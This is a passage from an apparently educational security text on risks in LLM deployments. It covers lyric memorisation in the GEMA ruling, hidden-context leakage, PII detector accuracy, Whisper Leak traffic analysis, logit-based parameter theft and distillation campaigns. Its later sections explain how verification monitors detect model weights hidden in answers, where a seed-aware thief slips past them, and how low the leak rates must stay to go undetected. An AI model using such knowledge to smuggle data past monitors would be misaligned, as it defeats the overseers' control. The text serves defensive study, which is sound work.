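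According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court found that ChatGPT versions 4 and 4o contained song lyrics in a form that users could reproduce, and it held that this memorisation counts as reproduction under copyright law. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. According to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, the court also found that the outputs infringed copyright, ordered disclosure and left the amount of damages to be decided later.

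On this reasoning, an output filter can solve only part of the problem, because the model's weights would still contain the lyrics even if the filter blocked every line. Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that providers may need to combine filters with licences or retraining for future versions.

The judgment is not final because OpenAI appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that the appeal was still open on 31 July 2026, when the lower court also ruled largely in GEMA's favour against the AI music company Suno over six songs. That second judgment was not final at the time. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) notes that the Munich court again treated memorisation in a model as copying, which directly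 contradicts a British court's ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty. The higher court in Munich could still overturn the OpenAI judgment or refer the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

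## Sensitive data disclosure: private information in the context

An assistant can also reveal information it never memorised, because the application adds private material to its context. The appliance shop writes the operator instructions, which it may want to hide from every customer. Retrieval adds documents and order records, and some assistants also have a memory that stores notes from earlier conversations. Whether the assistant may reveal this material depends on which customer is asking. Other customers' data can also enter the context by mistake, for example when a program saves the answer given to one person and reuses it for the next.

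### Operator instructions and hidden context

OWASP's 2026 ranking broadened the 2025 entry on system prompt leakage into one called hidden context exposure. According to SecureFlag, a company that trains developers in security, the new entry also covers retrieved policy text, descriptions of the tools a model can call, and any other rules the application adds. Akamai, which sells cloud and security services, counts this among the edition's most notable changes, along with the greater emphasis on agents. The two changes are related because an agent's context can reveal more than a simple chatbot's. A chatbot's system prompt may cover little more than tone and permitted topics, but an agent's context also lists the functions it can call, so an attacker who obtains the list learns what a manipulated agent could do.

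Exposing the hidden text does limited harm if it contains nothing an attacker can use. A customer who discovers the shop's 100-euro refund limit gains little as long as the payment software enforces it. If the limit exists only in the prompt, she knows which rule to try to make the model break. If a developer has also put the payment system's password in the prompt, she may be able to access that system directly. The password belongs in the payment software, which can use it without showing it to the model. SC Media reports that OWASP also advises against using hidden context as the only control on what a user is authorised to do.

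The shop can search the model's answers for sentences from its instructions, which is a reasonable way to detect leaks. But the search protects secrets poorly because the model may restate those sentences in other words.

### Card numbers and the Luhn test

Data with a fixed format is the easiest to find. A pattern search can pick out sixteen digits, and the Luhn test can then check whether they form a valid card number. Card issuers choose the last digit so that a certain sum comes to a multiple of ten. For the invented number 4000 1234 5678 9017, the test works like this:

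1. Starting with the second digit from the right, double every other digit. In left-to-right order, these digits are 4, 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 1, and they become 8, 0, 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 and 2.
2. Subtract 9 from every result above 9. This gives 8, 0, 2, 6, 1, 5, 9 and 2, which add up to 33.
3. Add the digits that were left alone: 0 + 0 + 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 0 + 7 = 27.
4. The total is 33 + 27 = 60, a multiple of ten, so the number passes.

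If the last digit were 8 instead of 7, the total would be 61 and the number would fail. Whatever the first fifteen digits are, exactly one of the ten possible last digits works, so a random sixteen-digit number passes one time in ten. If the shop's parcel numbers are effectively random, the test removes about 90% of the false alarms they cause. International bank account numbers have a stricter test, based on division by 97, that only about one random number in 97 passes.

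The surrounding words can settle many of the remaining cases. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a Cisco detector for personally identifiable information (PII). Its labelling rules count 1234-5678-9012-3456 as a card number if the text presents it as one, even though it fails the Luhn checksum. They exclude 4111 1111 1111 1111, which passes, if the text presents it as an order number. Hsu and Berlin prefer to run checksums after detection because the rules for valid numbers vary by country and an application may still need to review a partly masked number.

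### Names, secrets, known records and planted markers

Names and addresses have no checksum, so named-entity models find them by using the surrounding words to label each token as part of a name, part of an address, or not sensitive. Production systems often combine these models with pattern rules and classifiers, according to *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026).

A model of this kind depends heavily on the surrounding words. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested OpenAI's detector on short invented sentences. It found 91.9% of private telephone numbers when the words identifying the number came just before it, 57.4% when they came just after, and 31.8% when there were none. If an assistant answers "What's the number?" with only digits, the number is therefore especially hard to detect unless the check also receives the question.

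Secret scanners look for passwords, API keys and other credentials. Some providers begin every key with the same few characters, which a pattern can match. Other keys are long, random-looking strings that resemble the file hashes and sample keys common in program code. On a collection of such code, the Privacy Filter detected 96.5% of the secret text with a precision of 74.7%. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that it can miss credentials in new formats.

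The shop can also compare answers with its own customer records. Software first puts numbers into a standard form, so that "+44 7700 900123" matches "07700 900123". The check can store a keyed hash of each number, a fingerprint computed with a secret key, instead of a readable copy of the database. If the hashes used no key, a thief who took the list could hash every possible telephone number and look for matches. Exact matching is less useful for names, which many customers share, but a match on a telephone number identifies its owner.

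Another method is to plant a marker, such as a random 16-character string, in a confidential document. Using the digits 0–9 and letters a–f gives about 18 billion billion possible strings, so a match in an answer is almost certainly a leak. The check misses summaries and quotations that leave out the marker. The shop could also plant an invented customer in its database. Nobody has a legitimate reason to retrieve that record, so its appearance in an answer would show that access controls had failed. OWASP AI Exchange recommends watching for access to planted data when several agents work together.

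### How well personal-data detectors perform

The table shows how much the Privacy Filter's results vary with the test. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) is an outside evaluation on 32 benchmarks, three of which are in the table.

| Test data | Tested by | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented texts in several languages | De Bourcy and colleagues | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| Secrets in program code | De Bourcy and colleagues | 74.7% | 96.5% |
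| English customer support | Uppala | 46.2% | 84.1% |
| English financial documents | Uppala | 63.8% | 49.0% |
| Medical questions | Uppala | 32.4% | 81.8% |

De Bourcy and colleagues counted correctly labelled tokens, whereas Uppala required the exact start and end of each item. The stricter method lowered F1 on OpenAI's multilingual test by only about three points, so the difference in scoring probably explains little of the gap. The customer-support result is the most relevant to the shop, and more than half of the items flagged in that test were wrong.

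A detector's measured detection rate also depends heavily on how the test data is labeled. Hsu and Berlin's detector found 92.3% of the social security numbers in one multilingual dataset when scored against their own labels, but 23.7% when scored against the original ones. The original annotators had labeled many numbers as social security numbers even though nothing in the sentence identified them as such. In a sample of such disagreements across five categories, the judgments of two other language models matched the new labels about 70% of the time.

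Detectors of private information often perform worse outside English. For each category of data, Hsu and Berlin set a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. Their detector then found every card, social security and tax number in the English examples on which both sets of labels agreed, but only about 65% in Hindi and Telugu. A detector from NVIDIA found 65.5% in English and 41.1% in Hindi. The 0.1% limit applies separately to each of 12 categories, so an application that uses them all could wrongly flag up to 1.2% of conversations.

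In OpenAI's own tests, the Privacy Filter had a detection rate of 85.6% and a precision of 90.2% in Arabic. Uppala reports that it failed almost completely on names in Persian, which uses Arabic script, and Ukrainian, which uses Cyrillic, with F1 below 4% for both. Uppala's tests used general texts that may name public figures, whom the filter is designed to ignore, and it scored only 39.7% even in English. The filter may do better on private names than these figures suggest, but a shop with Ukrainian customers should test it on Ukrainian messages first.

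Every kind of detector does worse on broader tests. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages, with 51 types of personal data. F1 ranged from 19.5% for Presidio, a widely used tool that relies largely on rules, to 63.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the most sensitive types, such as religion and medical conditions, Presidio detected 7% and Claude 77%. Vats and colleagues caution that invented records may state such facts more clearly than real ones. Presidio also did badly across ten English sources in *PIIBench* (2026), with a precision of 15.2% and a detection rate of 12.7%.

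Combining detection methods can catch more personal data than using one alone. In *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025), a hybrid system detected 60.5% of personal data across 13 locales, compared with 43.7% for GPT-4o alone and 36.2% for named-entity models. The comparison with named-entity models is uneven because they covered far fewer types of data.

### Whose telephone number is it?

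Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant which telephone number the shop has for her order, and it replies, "The number is 07700 900123." This is good service if the number is hers, but a breach if the system retrieved the order of another customer with the same surname. The reply is identical in both cases, so a check of the text alone can't distinguish them.

A better detector wouldn't help, because finding a telephone number doesn't establish whether it is going to the right person. Suppose 1,000 answers a day contain a customer's telephone number and 10 of them go to the wrong person. A perfect telephone-number detector flags all 1,000, so its precision as a breach detector is 1%. If the shop blocks every flagged answer, it also blocks 990 that would have given customers their own details.

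Fine-tuning a detector to recognise whose data it has found may not solve this either. De Bourcy and colleagues raised precision from 41.4% to 96.3% on the dataset that supplied the table's medical questions by training on a tenth of its examples. But that dataset counts only the questioner's own details as personal data, and those are the details the shop's assistant is allowed to show her. More importantly, the detector learned from clues in the text, and "The number is 07700 900123" contains no clue about whose number it is.

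The missing information is what the customer has a right to see. The shop can establish this from her login session and the order database, so it should enforce access rights during retrieval by searching only the records she may read. The model can't reveal another customer's order if that order never enters its context, unless it memorised the details in training. Telling the model to ignore other customers' records is much weaker, because the records are still in its context and it can repeat them. Memory needs the same separation, with one store per customer.

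Access rights can still fail. A developer may let the search run under an account that can read everything, or the search index may keep a document's old permissions after somebody has restricted it. The output check then serves as a second safeguard by finding each telephone number in the answer and looking up its owner. The logged-in customer's own numbers can pass, as can the shop's published numbers. If a number belongs to anyone else, the application should block the answer and alert an engineer, because retrieval has probably gone wrong. Unknown numbers could go to an employee for review.

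To investigate a disclosure, an engineer needs a record of what retrieval did. OWASP AI Exchange recommends logging which passages were retrieved, whose access rights the search used and which filters it applied. It suggests storing identifiers and hashes instead of the passages, because a log containing private text could also leak.

Checking whether a user is allowed to see data doesn't prevent attacks like EchoLeak. The employee in that case was allowed to read the files, but injected instructions made the assistant send their contents to somebody else.

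### Copilot and the confidential emails

Companies can label an email as confidential and set data loss prevention rules that keep Microsoft 365 Copilot from processing it. In early 2026, a code error let Copilot Chat summarise labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders anyway, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*. Underhill (2026) writes in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* that the fault was first identified on 21 January. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that inboxes were unaffected and that Microsoft had deployed a fix.

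Microsoft's position was that nobody saw data they weren't already authorised to see. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) notes this but argues that it misses the point. If Microsoft is right, "exposed" is a strong word for what happened, because Copilot processed emails it was not supposed to process, but only for people who were already allowed to read them. A company may still have good reasons to keep Copilot from processing confidential emails. For instance, an employee could paste a summary into another document without realising that the source was confidential.

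A check of whether the user was entitled to the information would have allowed all of these summaries. A check could have caught them only if the application had supplied the labels of the source emails. Excluding labelled emails during retrieval is simpler, but administrators also need to test that exclusion in each product. CX Today's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* quotes Microsoft documentation saying that a label could exclude content from Copilot in certain Office apps but leave it available in Teams and Copilot Chat.

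### Working out a salary from two averages

Some leaks appear only when somebody combines several answers. Suppose the shop gives its managers an assistant that reports average salaries but never an individual's. In March, a manager learns that the six people in the warehouse earn an average of 50,000 euros. Dana joins in April, nobody else's pay changes, and the average for seven people is now 52,000. Dana's salary is therefore

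7 × 52,000 − 6 × 50,000 = 64,000 euros

Neither answer names Dana, and a rule that every average must cover at least five people would allow both. Rounding averages to the nearest thousand euros helps a little. Each average could then be off by up to 500 euros, and the estimate of Dana's salary by up to 7 × 500 + 6 × 500 = 6,500 euros.

A check with access to earlier answers could refuse the April question because the two groups differ by only one person. But two managers could each ask one question and share the answers, so the check would need to see what both had been told. Several software agents can cause the same problem, and OWASP AI Exchange recommends looking for agents whose separate requests together reconstruct restricted data. The shop could also add random noise to each average, as in differential privacy, but it would have to limit the number of answers because repeated questions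 gradually cancel out the noise.

SC Media reports that attackers may be able to infer information about another customer's documents in systems that several organisations share, even with authentication controls in place.

### Whisper Leak

A conversation can also leak information to someone who can't read its text. Chat services encrypt their traffic, which hides the content but not the size, since an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a small constant. When a service streams an answer one or a few tokens at a time, anyone who can observe the connection, such as an internet provider or another user of the same Wi-Fi network, can record the size and timing of each piece.

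McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether these records reveal the topic of a conversation. The Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They mixed in up to 11,716 unrelated questions and trained classifiers on the sizes and timings of the encrypted answers. They held back a fifth of the money-laundering questions for testing.

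They then estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the target topic. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier could find 20% of those conversations with 100% precision. For eight models, it could find half of them at the same precision.

The 100% precision figures are much less certain than they look, because they mean only that no false alarm occurred in a fairly small test. For four models, precision fell from 100% at a detection rate of 20% to 10.5% at a detection rate of 50%. A single false alarm among roughly 2,300 unrelated test questions would produce that drop, because the projection scales it up to the huge number of ordinary conversations. McDonald and Bar Or also advise reading the figures conservatively, though they found that the attack improved with more training data.

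An output check can't detect this leak, since the text of the answer may be harmless. Providers have to change how they send the answer. OpenAI began adding random text of varying length to each streamed piece, and Microsoft did the same on its Azure cloud service. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a shorter account of the research, reports that Mistral made a similar change and that xAI also deployed protections.

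McDonald and Bar Or measured the effect of three defences using AUPRC, a score that summarises precision across all detection rates and is 100% for a perfect classifier. The table gives their results for GPT-4o mini.

| Defence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

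Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical. This is plausible for a rare topic, since even a few false alarms in 10,000 conversations would outnumber the real cases. But random text hides packet sizes and not their timing, and 92.9% is still high enough to be useful to an attacker if the topic is common. Sending five tokens at a time worked much better for most of the other models tested. Fake packets preserve streaming speed but typically double or triple the traffic.

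Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues found similar leaks in ten open models (*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, 2026). From encrypted traffic alone, they identified which of six kinds of request a user had made, such as summarising or writing code, with an average accuracy of 76.7%, compared with about 17% for guessing. They also identified which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was working on, with up to 90.7% accuracy. The test of individual requests used only 60 different prompts, so accuracy could be lower on real conversations, which are more varied.

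Microsoft suggests that concerned users choose services that don't stream. An application that withholds each answer until its output check finishes can send the whole text at once, which removes the sequence of sizes and timings. An observer can still see roughly how long the answer is and how long it took.

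## Model theft: recovering parameters from outputs

Some APIs return numbers along with the text, such as the probability the model gave each token. The model calculates these numbers from its parameters, so an outsider who collects enough of them can sometimes recover some of the parameters nearly exactly. Training another model on the answers produces only an approximate copy of the original's behaviour.

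### A small model solved from three answers

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, demonstrated the problem on models far simpler than an LLM. One of them, logistic regression, estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

p = σ(w · x + β)

Here x is a list of d inputs, w contains one weight for each input, and β is a constant. The function σ turns a score into a probability, as it does in Anthropic's probe. It is reversible, so anyone who knows p can recover the score:

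ln(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + β

Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in the model's d + 1 unknown parameters, so d + 1 answers to suitably different inputs are enough to find them all.

Suppose the appliance shop charges other shops for estimates of whether a return is fraudulent. Its model has two inputs, how many returns the customer has made before and the price in hundreds of euros.

| Earlier returns | Price | Probability of fraud | ln(p / (1 − p)) |
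|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11.9% | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 26.9% | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 37.8% | −0.5 |

The first row gives β = −2. The second shows that an earlier return adds 1 to the score, and the third shows that 100 euros adds 1.5. The other shop now has the whole model and never needs to pay for another estimate. All three answers were correct, so checking their content would have found nothing wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of 41 queries to recover real models of this type, for less than ten cents at Google's prices. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training. Small neural networks took more queries. They used 11,125 to copy one with 2,225 parameters, and the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of test inputs.

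Returning only a label, such as "fraud" or "not fraud", instead of a probability meant the attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries, but it didn't stop them. Rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on attacks against softmax models, which extend logistic regression to several possible outcomes. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attacks, though they still worked much better than attacks using labels alone.

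### Why an LLM's scores reveal its last layer

These methods don't scale to LLMs, which have billions of parameters and many non-linear steps. But Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used the fact that the last step before the probabilities is linear. By that point, the model has condensed the context into a list of d numbers, the hidden state h. It multiplies h by a matrix W to get the logits z, one score for every token in the vocabulary:

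z = Wh

W has one row for each token in the vocabulary and d columns, where d is the model's width. The width is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. The smallest of Meta's original LLaMA models has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

As a result, the scores can't vary independently. The table shows the scores for three prompts from an invented model with four tokens and d = 2.

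| Token | Row of W | h = (2, 1) | h = (1, 3) | h = (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kettle | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| toaster | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| heater | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| lamp | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |

Suppose an outsider can see the three columns of scores but not W or the hidden states. The third column is twice the first minus the second. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns, because every hidden state is a combination of (2, 1) and (1, 3). The matrix of scores therefore has rank 2, meaning it has only two independent columns.

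The general argument is just as short. If Q contains the logits from many prompts, side by side, and H contains the corresponding hidden states, then

Q = WH

W has d columns, so the rank of Q can't exceed d. With enough varied prompts it will almost always reach d.

Real scores contain rounding errors, so no column is exactly a combination of others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular values, which measure how much a matrix varies in each independent direction. For the invented model, the singular values are √45 ≈ 6.7, √30 ≈ 5.5 and 0, and the two non-zero values give d = 2. For a real model, the values drop sharply after the first d but don't reach zero. The method found a width of 2,047 for an open model whose true width is 2,048. For GPT-2 Small, it found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

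The scores also reveal most of W. In the invented model, the first two columns of scores equal WG, where G is the matrix whose columns are the two hidden states:

G = [2 1; 1 3]

(The semicolon separates the rows.) The outsider doesn't know G and can't determine it from the scores, because for any invertible G,

(WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh

A model with WG as its last layer, and with its hidden states changed to match, would give exactly the same scores. The outsider can therefore recover W only up to multiplication by G, an unknown d-by-d matrix. The recovered rows still preserve relations between tokens. For example, the row for "heater" in W is the sum of the rows for "kettle" and "toaster", and the same is true of the recovered rows: (3, 4) = (2, 1) + (1, 3).

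### Five OpenAI models and what they gave away

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested the method on five models available on 1 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that all five recovered widths were correct.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
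| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

They recovered W itself only for ada and babbage, and later deleted the data. For the other three models, they estimated the cost of extracting W but did not extract it.

OpenAI asked them not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models. In the same month, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently described nearly the same method and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, at a cost of less than $1,000.

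W is a small part of a large model. In the LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, it contains 4,096 × 32,000 ≈ 131 million numbers, or 1.9% of the total, and in the version with 65 billion parameters its share is 0.4%. This layer can't generate text without the rest of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the non-linear layers before it, and no immediate practical consequences. A competitor could roughly estimate the model's size from its width, since larger models tend to be wider, but would still have to build nearly all of the model.

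### Withholding numbers instead of judging text

In 2024, the APIs returned log-probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, rather than all the logits. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant shared by all tokens, so it contains almost the same information. The APIs also let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely by adding a bias to their scores. Both features had legitimate uses, but together they exposed the scores of tokens outside the short list, because a customer could bias a token enough to bring it into the list.

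After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The paper discusses several possible defences:

- **Removing biases** prevents the attack but also removes a useful feature. A list of banned tokens would preserve some of its uses.
- **Forbidding biases and log-probabilities in the same request** leaves each available separately. It makes the attack about ten times more expensive, not impossible.
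- **Adding noise to the scores** can prevent the attack if there is enough of it, but makes the scores less useful to everyone.
- **Limiting biased requests per prompt** requires records pooled across all customers, because one attacker can open many accounts. Those records create a privacy risk of their own.

The first two are output controls, but unlike a guard model, they don't depend on what the text contains. The API omits a field or refuses a combination of settings for every customer. As with output encoding, there is no threshold to tune, but honest customers lose the feature too.

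A developer who uses a model to sort support emails, for instance, might send an email to an employee when the model's preferred category has a low probability. Without probabilities, the developer needs another way to find the doubtful cases. ConfGuard, the backdoor detector described earlier, also needs the probabilities. Biases help developers keep a model's output within a required format.

Outside auditors also lose a way to check which model a provider is running. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the relations between a model's scores identify the model. In the invented example, "heater" always scores the sum of "kettle" and "toaster". If the API one day returned scores of 2, 1, 5 and 1, a customer could tell that the last layer had changed. The same method could reveal that a provider had replaced its model unannounced or was selling somebody else's. Finlayson and colleagues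 therefore suggest that providers might keep the feature to maintain customers' trust. This seems reasonable for a provider concerned only with keeping one layer secret, but full probabilities also make it easier to train an imitation of the whole model.

### What the major APIs return now

OpenAI still offers both features for some models. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page that lists GPT-6 models, describes options to request the log-probabilities of up to 20 tokens at each position and set biases between −100 and 100. It warns that support varies, particularly among newer reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user quotes an error message saying that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. Other users got log-probabilities from models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 by turning off reasoning, but some requests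 for more than one alternative token failed with a server error.

Anthropic's interface for software written for OpenAI's API ignores requests for log-probabilities and biases, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

Google announced log-probabilities for Gemini and dropped them from newer models within about a year. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced the feature on Google's Vertex AI platform and promoted it as a way to build more reliable applications. Later, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on Google's developer forum why it worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with newer models. The reply was that 3.X models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities. It gave no reason, so preventing model theft may or may not have been the motive.

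### When the thief is inside the provider

A thief who controls the provider's servers can try to copy the whole weights file over the network instead of calculating parameters from the model's outputs. Providers can make this harder by limiting outgoing data, because the file is much larger than a text answer. If the servers running the model can send out only answers matched to customer requests, a large file transfer stands out or fails.

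The answers themselves then remain as a way out. Software on a compromised server could hide small pieces of the weights in its choice of words, and an accomplice posing as a customer could collect them. A guard model would find nothing wrong, since each answer could read normally. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose a check on whether the genuine model would have written the same text:

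1. A gateway records each prompt, each answer and the seed, a number that determines the model's random choices.
2. An isolated server picks some of these records at random, so that the thief can't predict which ones, and runs them through a trusted copy of the model.
3. For each position in the answer, the server calculates which token the seed prescribes and compares it with the one the customer received.
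4. Security staff investigate differences that are too large to be accidental.

The trusted copy already has the complete answer when it recomputes a sample, so it can process every position at once. This is typically three to ten times faster than generating one token after another.

Honest servers don't always match the trusted copy. They add numbers in varying orders, which causes tiny rounding differences, and these can change the result when two tokens are almost tied. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, rounding left the next token undetermined at only about 2% of positions. If the thief can choose between two tokens at those positions and nowhere else, the capacity is about

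0.02 × log₂ 2 = 0.02 bits per token

or 10 bits in a 500-token answer. This is a simplified estimate, and prompts written for the purpose might produce more near-ties.

For the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, Rinberg and colleagues report that verification reduced the information a thief could extract to less than 0.5%. They give the example of a 1,000-gigabyte model on a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day. If stolen data filled all of that traffic, the theft would take one day. At 0.5% of traffic, or 5 gigabytes a day, it would take at least 200 days, and by then the provider may have discovered the intrusion or replaced the model.

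The 200-fold slowdown probably overstates how much verification helps against a thief who wants the answers to look normal. Answers filled entirely with stolen data would be gibberish, so this thief would need much longer than a day even without verification.

The false positive rate is also unclear. The paper's abstract gives it as below 1% and its introduction as 0.01%. Even a rate of 0.01% could cause many false alarms if it applies to single tokens, since a busy service produces billions of tokens. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how to combine evidence from many tokens.

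### Combining weak evidence from many answers

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a rule under which the provider raises an alarm at the first token that the 2025 method classes as dangerous. They simulated streams of 250 answers by resampling recorded answers from four models. The rule raised an alarm on at least 98% of honest streams. It also missed every stream from a thief who didn't know the seed, because that thief chose only among likely tokens, which the method never classes as dangerous.

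Their alternative keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, the score rises if the answer contains a mismatch that rounding seldom explains, and otherwise it stays the same or falls. For example, suppose 10% of honest answers contain such a mismatch, and the monitor multiplies the score by 2.8 after those answers and by 0.8 after the rest. For honest traffic, the average factor is

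0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow. If theft raises the share of such answers to 50%, the score typically grows by about 50% per answer and passes 200 after about 13 answers.

The monitor raises an alarm when its score reaches 200. An honest system has at most a 0.5% chance of reaching that score, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another 0.5% for errors in measuring the honest rate brings the total false-alarm risk to at most 1%. This limit holds only while the mix of prompts and the server software stay as they were during calibration. The actual method averages seven such scores, each for a different size of mismatch.

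None of the honest streams in the test set off this alarm. The method detected every stream from a thief without the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. A thief who knows the seed is harder to catch because they can limit the changes to near-ties. On Qwen3-32B, the method always detected such a thief at 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, where honest mismatches are more common, it never detected one within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

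At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte file would take roughly 260 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400. Verification can therefore make stealing a large model very slow, but a short secret on the same server could still leak.

### Why access control and encryption come first

Verification depends on other defences. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the trusted server is uncompromised, that nobody can alter the logs, that the random selection stays secret and that the thief has no other way to send data out. Someone who can take over the servers that generate the answers may be able to take over the verifier too. They conclude that the scheme isn't enough on its own, and describe it as a way to detect hidden data rather than prevent theft.

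OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* recommends access control and encryption to protect a model in use. Access control limits which people and programs can read the weights or change the software that uses them. Encryption makes the weights on a stolen disk or backup unreadable without the key. But the server has to decrypt the weights to answer customers, so OWASP also suggests a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that keeps other software from reading what is inside.

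These measures can prevent the thief from getting the weights, including by routes that involve no output, such as copying the decrypted file to a portable drive.

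## Model theft: training a copy on the model's answers

A rival can imitate a model even if its weights are encrypted. In distillation, the rival trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher", such as the appliance shop's assistant. The student has different parameters and makes some mistakes of its own, but customers might not notice the difference.

Much distillation is legitimate. Google, for example, distils its Gemini Flash models from its larger Gemini models to offer customers something faster and cheaper (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Academic researchers also distil commercial models, and the companies mostly accept this if the result doesn't compete with them.

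### How the student learns

1. The rival chooses prompts that cover the skills it wants to copy. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, point out that good prompts are costly to produce in large numbers, so the rival may run out of them before it runs out of money for queries.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, perhaps discarding poor ones.
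3. It fine-tunes the student to give the saved answers a higher probability.

The third step minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the student predicts the teacher's text. If the student gives the m tokens of an answer the probabilities p₁ to p_m, each time with the question and the earlier tokens in its context, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_m)

Suppose the teacher's answer has three tokens, and the student first gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The loss is 3.2. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.4, and the student writes the same answer about 65% of the time. Over many thousands of answers, the student also learns patterns that carry over to new questions.

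The student learns faster if it also gets the teacher's probabilities, because they show how plausible each alternative token was. Providers that limit access to probabilities therefore hinder distillation as well as parameter recovery, but attackers can still train a student on the text alone.

The most useful text for training a copy is often the reasoning trace, in which a model works through a problem before giving its final answer. Libon and colleagues explain that a student model trained on traces learns how to break a problem down as well as what to answer.

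### How much a student gains

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, compared distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes its correct attempts more likely. When they trained open models on mathematics problems, reinforcement learning alone almost always produced a more accurate model than distillation alone. Their budget allowed them to combine the two methods only on the smaller models, where distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best.

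Their explanation is that distillation widens the range of problems the student can sometimes solve. If a student solves a hard problem in 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

so reinforcement learning usually has a correct attempt to build on. If the student never solves the problem, there is nothing to reinforce.

The combined training covered only mathematics and models of up to 3 billion parameters, far smaller than a leading commercial model. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers Anthropic's study of its own models, reports "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agent tasks from fewer exchanges than real campaigns have collected, but gives no figures. It also reports that distillation can help a student model gain dangerous biological or cyber skills even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects,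 and that the teacher's safeguards don't transfer to the student.

### Sixteen million unremarkable exchanges

One prompt that Anthropic published asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with complete and transparent reasoning. A guard model should pass both this prompt and a good answer to it, since many honest customers write something similar. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the distillation campaign stood out because variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

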